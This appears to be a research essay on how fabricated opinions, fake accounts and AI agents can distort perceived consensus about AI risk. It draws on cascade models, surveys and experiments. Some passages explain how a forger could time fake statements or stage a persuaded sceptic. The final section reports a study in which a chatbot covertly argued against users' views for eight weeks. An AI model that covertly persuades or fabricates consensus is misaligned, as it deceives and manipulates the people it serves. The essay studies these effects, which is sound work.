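Uncertainty pulls guesses towards 50%, which could explain all of the 23-point error on benchmarks and all but about 8 points of the 30-point error on scaling. It can't explain the 14-point error on explainable models. The rest of the scaling error may reflect fashion, because scaled-up models were getting most of the attention in 2022.

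Respondents who said they were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors, 20.9 points on average, compared with 18.5 for those who were slightly confident. The average guess can also be accurate when many individual guesses are not. For example, 41% of respondents agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems, and the average guess was accurate, but 31% thought that fewer than a fifth of their colleagues would agree.

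There appears to be no later repeat of this survey. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers a few questions about other people's views, but the answers can't be checked against a true figure. They asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines will outperform humans at every task, and 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". The survey also found that 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers who believe this may well discount a poll showing public alarm, whether the alarm is real or fabricated.

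### Students who use AI and students who seem to

A newer result concerns the use of AI rather than its risks. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* describes an anonymous survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates, in which 60% said they used AI tools and 90% said they thought the average student did. The researchers suspect that students under-report their own use out of shame. In a separate survey of 98 undergraduates, respondents associated admitting to AI use with being lazy or unable to do the work. The researchers also suggest that students overestimate AI use because they often see it on laptop screens and hear about it in conversation on campus.

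A third possibility is that the 90% who said the average student uses AI are right, because if 60% of students use AI, the average student does. According to KQED, one question asked about the respondent and the other about a typical student, and nobody guessed a percentage. The 30-point gap is therefore weak evidence of misperception, and it doesn't directly bear on beliefs about catastrophe.

### The missing surveys

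No published survey seems to have asked the public or legislators to estimate how many other people worry about catastrophic risk from AI. The evidence about staff at AI companies is mostly anecdotal. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI executives, Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane, seem to have underestimated how angry their employees would be about Leading the Future, a political fund the two had backed. The fund launched with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after the backlash.

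This gap limits what anyone can claim about fabricated consensus and AI. Suppose fake accounts spent six months playing down AI risk, and a poll then found Americans guessing that 45% of other Americans worried about human survival, below even the 57% that uncertainty alone would produce. Without an earlier guess to compare it with, nobody could tell whether the fake accounts had lowered the guess or it had always been that low. The same would be true of a campaign that played the risk up. For now, claims that fabrication has changed what people think others believe about AI risk have to rest on experiments or on evidence from other subjects.

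### How politicians judge what voters want

Politicians often misjudge public opinion, even though they have more reason than most people to know it. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 American politicians' estimates of opinion in their own districts on nine issues in 2012 and 2014. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. According to Good Authority's summary of an earlier draft, conservative politicians were off by more than 20 points and liberal ones by several, and neither campaigning nor winning an election made their estimates more accurate.

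Their staff make similar mistakes. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors in 91 congressional offices to estimate their districts' support for five policies, including background checks for gun sales and limits on carbon dioxide (Columbia Magazine, *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion*). Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information gave more skewed estimates. Aides also tended to assume that their constituents agreed with them. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* reports the same habit among lobbyists, officials and media figures.

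Some of this may again be the pull towards 50%, since the liberal position is popular on issues such as background checks. But uncertainty can't easily explain why the errors grow with reliance on particular interest groups.

In *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found from interviews and a survey of staff that congressional offices both respond to the opinions that reach them and seek opinions from stakeholders. An office that counts letters will count forged ones too unless somebody checks. An interested group can also supply real letters from people who would never have written unprompted. Forging letters and prompting them work equally well for a company that opposes AI rules and for a campaign that wants them.

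Nobody has measured which way American legislators misjudge voters on AI. If the older pattern holds, they underestimate the demand for regulation. Their aides' own views may or may not push them in the same direction. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the congressional staff surveyed wanted a mix of federal and state rules on AI. Annenberg asked the public to choose between federal and state leadership, without offering a mix, and 33% weren't sure.

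A legislator may know exactly what voters want and still stay silent. Wilkins attributes politicians' reluctance to take on the AI industry to fear of its election spending.

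## How a few false statements can start a cascade

Nobody has measured how fabricated opinions affect beliefs about AI risk, but economists and sociologists have modeled mathematically how a few early statements can sway a large group. In information cascade models, people treat earlier statements as evidence and change their own beliefs. In threshold models, people keep their beliefs and decide whether to speak based on how many others have spoken. Forgers can exploit the first process to change what people believe and the second to change who speaks.

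### Two statements are enough

The standard cascade model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). In it, people decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour, but the same reasoning works for statements about AI. Suppose a long line of researchers is judging whether a new AI model deceives the people who test it, and it does. Each researcher has tried the model alone and formed a private impression that has a 70% chance of being right. They announce their verdicts in turn, each after hearing all the earlier ones. Everyone is honest and starts out thinking that yes and no are equally likely.

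A cascade starts as soon as one side is two statements ahead. The first researcher reports her impression. If the second has the same impression, he agrees with her. If his differs, the two cancel out, and by one common convention he goes with his own. So the first two statements each reveal an impression, but the third may not. Each impression shifts the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or 7 to 3. If the first two researchers said no, the odds favour no by 49 to 9, and a third researcher whose own impression was yes can only bring them down to 7 to 3, so she says no too. The fourth knows that she would have said no in any case, so he learns nothing from her and faces the same choice.

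The first two impressions are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. With probability 0.42 they split, which puts the group back where it began. If *P* is the chance that the group settles on the truth, then *P* = 0.49 + 0.42*P*, so *P* = 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. On average, the group settles after three or four statements. If 100 researchers wrote down their verdicts before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

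Now suppose the first speaker is a fake who says no, and nobody suspects it. The next researcher has to say yes (probability 0.7) to even the count, so the chance of settling on the truth falls to 0.7 × 0.84, or 0.59. If the first two speakers are fakes who say no, the chance falls to zero, because every later researcher says no, including the seven in ten whose own impression was yes.

The timing of fake statements matters more here than their number. One fake "no" lowers the chance that the correct view prevails by 25 percentage points if it is the first statement, and by 59 points if it comes right after an honest researcher's mistaken "no". Once a cascade is under way, a fake "no" has no effect, because Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that people disregard a lone dissenter. The effects are the same if the model is honest and the fake answer is that it deceives its testers.

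People in a cascade are less sure than they sound. A researcher who says no even though her own impression was yes thinks there is a 70% chance that no is right, and the thousandth person to speak is no surer than the third. A poll of their confidence would show much less agreement than a count of their yes or no statements.

The results depend on how undecided people choose and how accurate private impressions are. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that an undecided person tosses a coin instead of following their own impression. The group then settles on the truth 75% of the time, but a single false opening statement cuts this to 26%, compared with 59% when undecided people follow their own impressions. Groups are therefore much easier to mislead when undecided people don't trust themselves. If private impressions are right only 55% of the time, which may be generous for a member of the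 public judging a technical claim about AI, the group settles on the truth 60% of the time without fakes and 33% of the time after one false opening statement.

Yes-or-no statements are also part of the problem, because the next speaker learns much less from "I'm not worried" than from "I'd put the chance at 20%." Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Lee showing that groups with a continuous range of choices generally converge on the right answer. They point out that wrong cascades occur in a similar model with a continuous range of options, published independently by the economist Abhijit Banerjee in 1992, only because of its unusual rewards.

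### When people know that some statements are fake

So far nobody has suspected anything. In Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, everyone knows what share of the statements are fake, though not which ones. Call this share *f*, and suppose that the fakes always say no. A "no" then comes either from a fake or from an honest person with that impression, and it shifts the odds towards no by a factor of

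(*f* + 0.7(1 − *f*)) / (*f* + 0.3(1 − *f*)).

With no fakes, each "no" statement multiplies the odds by 7/3, or 2.33. At *f* = 0.4 it multiplies them by 0.82/0.58, or 1.41. Two "no" statements then multiply the odds by 2.0, too little to outweigh one contrary impression, worth 2.33. Three multiply them by 2.8, so it takes three in a row to start a cascade. A "yes" still counts in full because all the fakes are "no" statements.

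The table shows how often the group settles on "no" when the true answer is "yes". The last column follows from Poojary and Berry's formulas.

| Share of statements that are fake | Nobody suspects fakes | Everyone knows the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 26% | 22% |
| 20% | 38% | 26% |
| 30% | 52% | 35% |
| 32% | 55% | 22% |
| 40% | 66% | 30% |

When nobody suspects that any statements are fake, adding more fakes always helps the forger, and a false outcome becomes as likely as a true one when about 29% of statements are fake. When people know the share of fakes, adding more sometimes hurts the forger. At about 31%, two "no" statements are no longer enough to start a cascade, and the forger's chance of success drops abruptly from 37% to 21%. It then climbs until the share reaches about 48%, when people start to need four "no" statements. In this example, the forger's chance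 never exceeds 37% if people know the share, and it is about 34% when nearly every statement is fake.

A very small share of fakes can also backfire. Without fakes, one "yes" and one "no" cancel out. If people suspect that even a few "no" statements are fake, the "yes" counts for slightly more, and one further "yes" is then enough to start a cascade instead of two. This lowers the chance that people settle on "no" from 16% to 14% when the true answer is yes, and from 84% to 75% when it is no. A campaigner who adds a few fake statements supporting a true claim about AI, whether reassuring or alarming, can therefore make people less likely to accept it.

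Suspicion alone can do more damage than that. If everyone believes that 40% of statements are fake "no" statements, when in fact none are and the true answer is no, the same formulas give the group only a 54% chance of settling on the truth, compared with 84% if nobody were suspicious. This drop is an example of the liar's dividend. If the true answer were yes, the same false suspicion would raise the chance of reaching it to 97%, so a rumour of bots helps whichever side the bots supposedly oppose.

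These results depend on people knowing the exact share of fakes and which side the fakes support. Real readers only guess, and their guesses probably differ by political affiliation. The drops are also abrupt because everybody gets an equally reliable impression with only two possible values. If impressions varied in strength, people wouldn't all start needing a third "no" at the same moment, and the drops would probably be gentler.

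Both sides of a debate may also have forgers. Han (2024), in *Markovian Analysis of Information Cascades with Fake Agents*, added a second group of fakes who always give the opposite answer. Over most of the range, this made wrong cascades less likely and smoothed out the drops. But both kinds of fake still make every statement less informative, and in a real debate they are unlikely to appear in proportions that offset each other.

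### Thresholds for speaking up

Cascade models explain little about people who know what they think but keep quiet. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a *threshold*, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as the crowd grows, and he also listed strikes and voting. Timur Kuran applied similar reasoning to preference falsification. He argued that people who hide their opposition to a regime each have a point at which they will show it, and that this is why the revolution in Iran and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised almost everyone.

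The 100 employees of an AI company might all privately worry about its products but differ in how many colleagues they must hear from before saying so. One will speak unprompted, one has a threshold of one colleague, one has a threshold of two, and so on up to 99. The first employee speaks, which prompts the second, and eventually everyone has spoken. If the employee with a threshold of one is replaced by someone with a threshold of two, the first employee speaks and nobody follows. Granovetter used two such crowds to warn against inferring what people want from what a group does. In his version, which was about a riot, newspapers would have described the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

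A single fake speaker changes the outcome in the second crowd. With one real speaker and one fake, both people with threshold 2 speak up, then the person with threshold 3, and eventually all 100. The forger could delete the fake as soon as those two had spoken, since three real speakers are enough to keep the cascade going. The fake gets people to voice opinions they already held, without persuading anyone, and afterwards they have a more accurate picture of what their colleagues think.

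Fakes can hide real opinion just as easily. Suppose the first crowd's thresholds are shares of the group, running from 0% to 99%, and somebody adds one fake member who never speaks. The first speaker is now one of 101 members, or 0.99% of the group. That is just below the next person's 1% threshold, so the other 99 real people stay silent. On social media, a forger could do the same with fake accounts that visibly aren't worried.

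Thresholds also don't show whether people are sincere. The 100 employees could instead be privately calm and repeat a colleague's alarm because they don't want to seem careless. One fake statement would then produce 100 insincere ones, and an outsider who only counted statements couldn't tell this case from one where the employees meant what they said. This makes it hard to know what to conclude when a fake is discovered. A company could use the fake first statement to dismiss 100 genuine complaints, or a campaigner could defend 100 insincere ones by pointing out that they came from real people.

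In both of these examples, adding or removing one person changes the whole outcome. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, tested what happens when people sometimes speak too early or too late. They simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds averaged 25. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone. When people made random errors about 3% of the time, all of the cascades did, usually within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about 10 rounds, while groups of 10 remained unpredictable.

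In a large public whose members strongly want to speak, somebody will probably break the silence by accident, and a fake voice only makes that happen sooner. One voice matters more in a small group, such as a research team or a committee, but its members usually know each other and would notice a stranger. Forgers probably have the most influence in groups of a few hundred people who don't all know each other, such as a professional mailing list. Macy and Evtushenko also found that errors could set off cascades in groups with too few people willing to speak first, and that errors never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded.

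### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt ran the best-known test of the cascade model in 1997. Participants took turns looking privately at a ball drawn from one of two urns and announcing which urn they thought it came from. In most rounds where earlier announcements made a cascade possible, people followed the others against the evidence of their own draw.

Later experimenters were less sure that Anderson and Holt's results showed people reasoning as the model assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, noted that those results fitted the theory "amazingly well", but found little support for it in their own experiment. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated the test with 227 people and found that fewer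 than 10% could make the necessary deductions.

People who stick to their own impression are harder to mislead, and their statements stay informative for everyone after them. If all 100 people in a group did this, two fake opening statements would be only two of 102 statements. Laboratory experiments may overstate this independence, however, because participants had just seen a ball themselves, and few members of the public have comparable first-hand evidence about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. People who misunderstand cascades can also err in the other direction. Someone who counts 50 copied statements as 50 separate opinions will be far surer of the majority view than someone who knows that every statement after the second is repetition. The experiments with false majorities in the next section are closer to what online readers face.

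### Bots in simulated networks

In both kinds of model, everybody sees everything, whereas social media users mostly see the accounts they follow. Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence on a network of people who spoke or went quiet according to the opinions around them. One opinion came to dominate, and in 60 to 70% of runs it was the view of the best-connected person. When opinion was highly polarised, bots making up 2 to 4% of the network could be enough to tip the opinion climate in two out of three cases, depending on their position and the network's density.

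That figure may be less alarming than it sounds. If the two sides began about equally strong, each would have won roughly half the runs without bots, so winning two in three would be a gain of about one run in six. The simulation also doesn't show how lopsided opinion would respond, and American opinion on regulating AI is lopsided. A few bots seem much more likely to matter where opinion is evenly split, as it is on whether AI will do more good or harm.

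Real bots' posts spread quickly even though they reach few human users directly. Keijzer and Mäs examined this puzzle in *The strength of weak bots*. In their simulation, bots with little direct contact could still spread falsehoods because the few people they influenced went on to influence others. Counting how many people saw a fake account may therefore understate its effect. But the Russian Twitter campaign of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinion, so this remains only a possibility for real networks.

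### Tight and loose cultures

*The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) presents a model that combines what people believe, what they think others believe, and what they say in public, all of which fabrication can change. Each of 10,000 simulated people has a private attitude towards an old norm and a new one, and a belief about the average attitude of others. At each step, they publicly support one of the norms or say nothing, after weighing the benefits and drawbacks of speaking, the discomfort of contradicting themselves, and what they think others want. Then their attitude and their belief about others both shift a little towards what they have just seen.

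Gavrilets and colleagues found that people misjudge each other even if nobody lies or stays silent, because private attitudes change faster than beliefs about others. The size and duration of the error depend on how strictly a culture enforces its norms. In loose cultures the error quickly reaches a sharp peak and then fades, while in tight cultures it builds more slowly and lasts longer. In both it eventually disappears, at least when everyone can observe the whole population, but this may take a long time. The researchers estimate that 500 steps could correspond to 50 to 100 days for a daily habit such as recycling, or to 10 to 40 years for an issue people encounter only every few weeks.

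They suggest this as a reason why Geiger and colleagues found signs, though weak ones, that people in looser countries misjudge climate opinion more.

The model excludes distorted information by design, so it has no fake statements, but its equations show where they would enter. People in the model observe the average position of those who speak, which is (*p* − *q*)/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are the shares of the population speaking for each side. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 10 say they are worried about AI, 5 say they aren't, and 85 say nothing. The average among the 15 who speak is (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33 towards worry. Adding five fake unworried voices, equal to only 5% of the town's population, brings it to zero. At zero, visible opinion no longer pulls people's own attitudes either way, and beliefs about others drift towards an even split.

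The model's assumptions also imply that the kind of damage would depend on culture. People in loose cultures treat what others do as a fairly reliable sign of what they think, so fake statements should change both their own beliefs and their perception of others' beliefs faster. People in tight cultures discount what they see others do, but what they believe others want has more influence on what they say, so a fake majority that convinced them would silence more of them. Gavrilets and colleagues based the parameters on theory and haven't estimated them from data, so these predictions still need testing.

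### Order, visibility and outside evidence

The original cascade model has people speak in a strict order, which rarely happens online. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that this matters little as long as decisions are reasonably sequential. In their model, seeing how many more people chose one option than the other is as useful as seeing the full history. So a running count of likes can start a cascade just as well as a comment thread can. Cascades also occur if people see only the last few speakers.

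Groups are better protected when several people commit to a view before they see anyone else's. If nine researchers who are each right 70% of the time write down their verdicts in private, the majority is right 90% of the time. If someone adds two fake verdicts for the wrong answer, the majority of the eleven is still right 73% of the time. If the researchers instead gave their verdicts in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, two fakes at the start would reduce that chance to zero. Polls that hide their running results have this protection, unlike petitions that show a rising counter.

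Real speakers also differ in reputation. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first speaker is known to have better information than everyone else, all the others follow. A forger can therefore start a cascade with one fake statement if it passes as an expert's, but needs two if they pass as coming from ordinary members of the public.

Equal visibility is the least realistic assumption for a platform whose software decides who sees what. The software's choices can help or hinder a forger. Granovetter noted that a cascade can stall because the next person to act doesn't know those who already have, and Gavrilets and colleagues found that in networks, misperceptions can persist locally even after long periods. Fakes that few people see early on may likewise fail to spread. But if a platform promotes posts that get quick reactions, fake early likes would show everyone the same first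 few statements, recreating the model's strict order.

Outside evidence is the best defence in these models. A cascade is based on only a couple of real impressions, so one public fact can break it and make people use their own judgment again, even if that fact is less informative than a single person's impression. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often 1,000 people would end up in the right cascade if private impressions were right 75% of the time. The figure was 81% with no public information, 86% with an average of one public release, and 98% with an average of ten. In a New Mexico village they describe, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much rose from zero to 60% in two years. Two years later it was back down to 3% because the growers disliked the taste.

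Evidence about AI risk is much patchier. Exam results can show whether AI tutors help children, so a false consensus about that should be fairly short-lived. Comparable results on human extinction would come too late to be useful. Tests of current models, accidents and warnings from insiders like those of September 2026 do provide partial evidence, and by this reasoning even a little of it could break a false consensus in either direction. But most people hear of such evidence through other people's summaries and reactions, which forgers can also fake. A fabricated test result could just as easily break a cascade toward a true belief.

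## Experiments that showed people a false majority

In the cascade models, people treat other people's statements as evidence. Experimenters can test this assumption by making up the statements. They plant comments, cast votes or program chatbots to agree with each other, randomly choose which participants see this, and compare the groups' opinions afterward.

### One voice that sounds like several

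People judge how common an opinion is partly by how familiar it feels. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) showed this in six experiments with American students. In the first, 177 students read comments on preserving open land that supposedly came from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners. Some read one comment, some read three comments by three different homeowners, and some read the same three comments all attributed to one homeowner. The students then guessed what share of New Jersey homeowners supported the idea. The average guess was 57% after one comment, 72% after three comments by three people and 66% after three comments by one person.

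Weaver and colleagues put the influence of one person speaking three times at 90% of that of three people. This figure seems to be the ratio of the two guesses, 66 to 72, and on that measure a single comment already has about 80% of the influence of three people. Measured as an increase over a single comment, Jim's repetition added 9 points and two extra people added 15, so repetition had about 60% as much effect. That share varied a lot between experiments. In one with 60 students about hiring a chief executive, one person repeating an opinion had as much influence as three people.

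Repeating an opinion can make it seem more widely shared even when people know that only one person wrote it. In another experiment, 305 students read an email from a member of a fictional Belgian party, and some saw the text three times, apparently because of a software fault. The repetition raised the average estimate of support for its view within the party from 38% to 44%. The result held among students who correctly reported that one person had written the email and that the copies were identical.

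People who know a group's opinions are less easily misled by one member's repeated comments, at least briefly. When the repeated comments came from a Republican who wanted the party to soften its position on abortion, they did not raise students' guesses about Republican opinion. When they came from a member of the fictional Belgian party, the average guess rose from 43% to 63%. Princeton students knew that most of their peers opposed opening professional schools, such as a law school, and one student's repeated comments in favor did not change their guesses about campus opinion if they answered at once. But after they spent about five minutes reading an unrelated science article, students who had read the repeated comments rated campus support at 4.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 among those who had read a single comment. Weaver and colleagues think an opinion can still feel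 familiar after people forget where they heard it.

People know less about American opinion on AI risk than about Republicans' views on abortion, but more than about the views of a fictional Belgian party. They have seen headlines about polls, but most would struggle to say whether a third or two-thirds of the public fears extinction from AI, so a loud minority could sway their guess.

### Counting sources

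Weaver and colleagues asked people what they thought others believed. They cite a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which a student who gave three arguments for a comprehensive exam persuaded listeners no more than a student who gave one. But when several outlets repeat a claim, readers may come to believe it themselves.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, ran five experiments, each with 240 Americans in three groups of 80. One group read a positive and a negative article about Japan's economy. A second group read four positive articles and one negative, each citing a different expert. A third group read the same five articles, except that all four positive ones cited the same expert. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. The table shows how much more confident the second and third groups were than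 the first.

| Claim | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy will keep improving (news articles) | +15 | +13 |
| Sweden should adopt a new tax policy (student essays) | +12 | +11 |
| Japan's economy again, but readers first had to identify the sources | +14 | +11 |
| A bear was on a school campus (news articles) | +23 | +4 |

In the remaining experiment, participants first said which kind of agreement they found more believable, and half chose agreement among independent sources. Among that half, confidence then rose by 20 points with four sources and by 14 points with one source cited four times, a difference too small to rule out chance in groups of that size.

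Four sources came out slightly ahead of one repeated source every time, so people seem to distinguish the two, but only barely. Readers might also reasonably give the repeated expert some extra credit, since four journalists may pick the same person because they know that person is good. The student essays were meant to remove this reason, but the students might also have all cited the most convincing source.

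People did discount repetition when the claim was about a bear that anyone on campus could have seen. The claim that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe is much more like the one about the Japanese economy, while a claim that a particular model broke into a company's network is more like the one about the bear.

The result is not secure, because the one attempt by other researchers to repeat it that is recorded in FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, failed (published in 2023). A different team, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, has since found a limit to the effect. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), they showed 132 people up to ten mock social media posts in which news outlets quoted experts in favor of genetically modified crops. Over the first few posts, confidence rose about equally whether the outlets quoted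 one expert or several. After that, it kept rising only for people who saw several experts. The same thing happened with 146 people who saw posts against the crops. But only a minority of people may be sensitive to sources. In an experiment by Alister and colleagues that the paper describes, only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent sources.

In all of these experiments, anyone who looked at the names could see the repetition. Forgers hide it by inventing separate people, so an undetected fake crowd should influence people more like four different experts than like one expert quoted four times. It would probably keep working as the crowd grew to ten.

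### Planted comments

In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (2021), Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments that posed as the views of ordinary users. According to Euromaidan Press' *Pro-Kremlin disinformation is often able to influence people's opinions, research shows*, the comments appeared in pairs under invented Facebook previews of news stories on three issues. They changed readers' opinions and made them less certain. In a related paper, *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, Zerback and Töpfl also measured readers' impressions of public opinion. According to the University of Passau, a few fake comments were enough to bias those impressions in the direction the comments favored.

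These comments made claims about who was to blame for events in Syria and elsewhere. Readers may have changed their views because of the claims or because two people seemed to believe them, and the design can't separate the two effects.

The best check on laboratory experiments with comment threads is a Facebook study, Donati and Song's *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026). For the study, Color of Change, a racial justice organisation, ran advertisements that reached about 1 million American users. Each user saw a post with no comments, two supportive comments, two hostile comments or one of each. Real users had written all the comments under an earlier round of the same posts, and a filter hid any new ones. Compared with no comments, hostile comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% and clicks to the organisation's website by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect.

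Because Facebook data record clicks rather than attitudes, Donati and Song also ran a survey experiment with the same posts and comments. Hostile comments made attitudes less favorable to the organisation's cause and cut donations to it by 7.2%, with no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats. Comments that agreed with the post had little effect, perhaps because they only restated it. Kluck, Schaewitz and Krämer's *Doubters are more convincing than advocates* similarly found that doubting comments under false news stories affected credibility more than approving ones did.

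If this holds for AI, fake comments are more effective when they attack a post than when they praise it. Someone who wants to play down AI risk would plant scoffing comments under a warning, and someone who wants to play it up would plant alarmed ones under a company's reassuring announcement. The post may reach more people, because hostile comments draw clicks, but persuade fewer of them.

### What warnings do for readers

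In psychology, *inoculation* typically means warning people that someone will try to mislead them, often while giving them a weak version of the argument and a rebuttal. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle tested three kinds of inoculation. Only the kind that rebutted the specific arguments the fake comments later made gave any protection, and that protection didn't last. The experiments on perceived opinion had the same outcome.

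*Protecting Against Disinformation* (Boman, 2023) reports a more hopeful result from an online experiment with 534 people. Warning them before an astroturf attack on an organisation made the attack less persuasive, and worked better than staying silent, which is the common advice. This is compatible with the findings of Zerback and colleagues, because an organisation that expects a particular accusation can rebut it in advance, the one kind of warning that worked in their research. A platform or a newspaper can't do this for every argument that fake accounts might make about AI.

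Warnings about repetition have a different weakness, since people can recognize a repeated source and still be swayed by it. Readers in Yousif and colleagues' experiments named the sources correctly, and half the people in one experiment knew that independent sources deserved more trust, yet the repeated source still raised their confidence. Explaining how the sources reached their conclusions seems to help more. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes an experiment in which the illusion shrank when people learned how the original sources had used evidence. A note of this sort under a widely shared AI forecast could say that all five articles rest on one survey, but the Princeton result gives reason to doubt that it would keep working once readers had forgotten it.

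### Votes and the willingness to speak

A vote contains no argument, so planting one comes close to a pure test of how apparent numbers affect people. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some comments on a social news site a fake first vote. A positive vote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25%. A negative vote had no lasting effect because readers corrected it. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, calls the result path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends on how it happened to start. Cascade models predict this behavior, and it appeared here in ordinary users who did not know about the experiment.

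Muchnik and colleagues attribute the rise to changed opinions, more people voting, and a general habit of upvoting on the site. So the 25% includes people who came to like the comment more and people who would have liked it anyway but were prompted to vote. The effect also varied by topic and by whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to arguments about AI.

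On Facebook, hostile comments also made people more active, mostly in conservative areas. Noelle-Neumann's theory would predict this, because conservatives who disliked the post could see that someone else had already objected. In progressive areas the estimates were small and imprecise, so there is no clear evidence that two hostile comments silenced the post's supporters. But Donati and Song worked with totals for each advertisement, so they can't tell whether viewers spoke up because they saw that someone agreed with them or because the comments caught their attention.

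Schäfer, Müller and Ziegele (2022), in *The double-edged sword of online deliberation*, found that evidence-based comments both lowered and raised people's intention to join a discussion. That fits the weak link between perceived support and willingness to speak in the pooled spiral-of-silence studies. The experimental evidence is thinnest for effects on willingness to speak.

### Groups of AI agents

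Since 2024, experimenters have also used chatbots as the majority. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. One issue was whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads. The content was the same however many agents presented it, which isolates the effect of their number. The agents agreed with each participant on one issue and disagreed on the other.

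When the agents disagreed with them, people who talked to three agents moved 0.5 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who talked to one moved 0.2 points away. Five agents were no more persuasive than three. After talking to one agent, 1 of 31 people said they had felt pressure to agree, as did 4 of 33 after three and 6 of 30 after five. One participant compared the five agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of".

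The participants knew that they were talking to machines, and Song and colleagues found no sign that agreement among agents made an opinion seem more accurate. People seem to have sensibly treated the agreement as one system repeating itself, but they still felt the social pressure. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) objects that this kind of finding may not extend to factual questions, where agreement among AI advisers could still pass for evidence, because people may care more about fitting in than about accuracy on social issues with no provably right answer.

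The experiment is suggestive at best, because it had only about 30 people per group and found a clear effect on just one of the two topics. Earlier experiments with robots had mixed results too. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often went along with a group of actors who gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two robot versions of Asch's experiment, one that found significant conformity and one that didn't. Its own experiment found that people tend to follow an AI that they watch being persuaded. A forger could stage this in a comment thread, with one fake sceptic who is slowly persuaded.

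In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people in groups of humans and AI agents were less likely to adopt a partner's wording if they thought the partner was an AI. Pressure to match the group had the opposite effect, and it grew as the share of agents rose because the agents made the group's expressions more alike. People who didn't detect the agents would feel only the pressure to match the group, so experiments with openly labelled agents may understate the influence of hidden ones.

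### Argument and numbers

Much of the public worry about AI and opinion is based on a separate set of experiments, in which one chatbot argues with one person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Talking to an AI about a UK policy question, typically for 14 minutes, moved people about 13 points towards its side on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved people about 8 points. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached on its methods.

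*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion on people who hadn't agreed to an argument. The researchers recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot service they had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) when the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

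The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero. On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.36 and 0.034 standard deviations, respectively, and the smaller one was barely detectable.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When it did raise the subject, it spent a median of 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing also accounts for some of the gap in effect between the two, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended. Even so, users in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and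 were less willing to recommend it.

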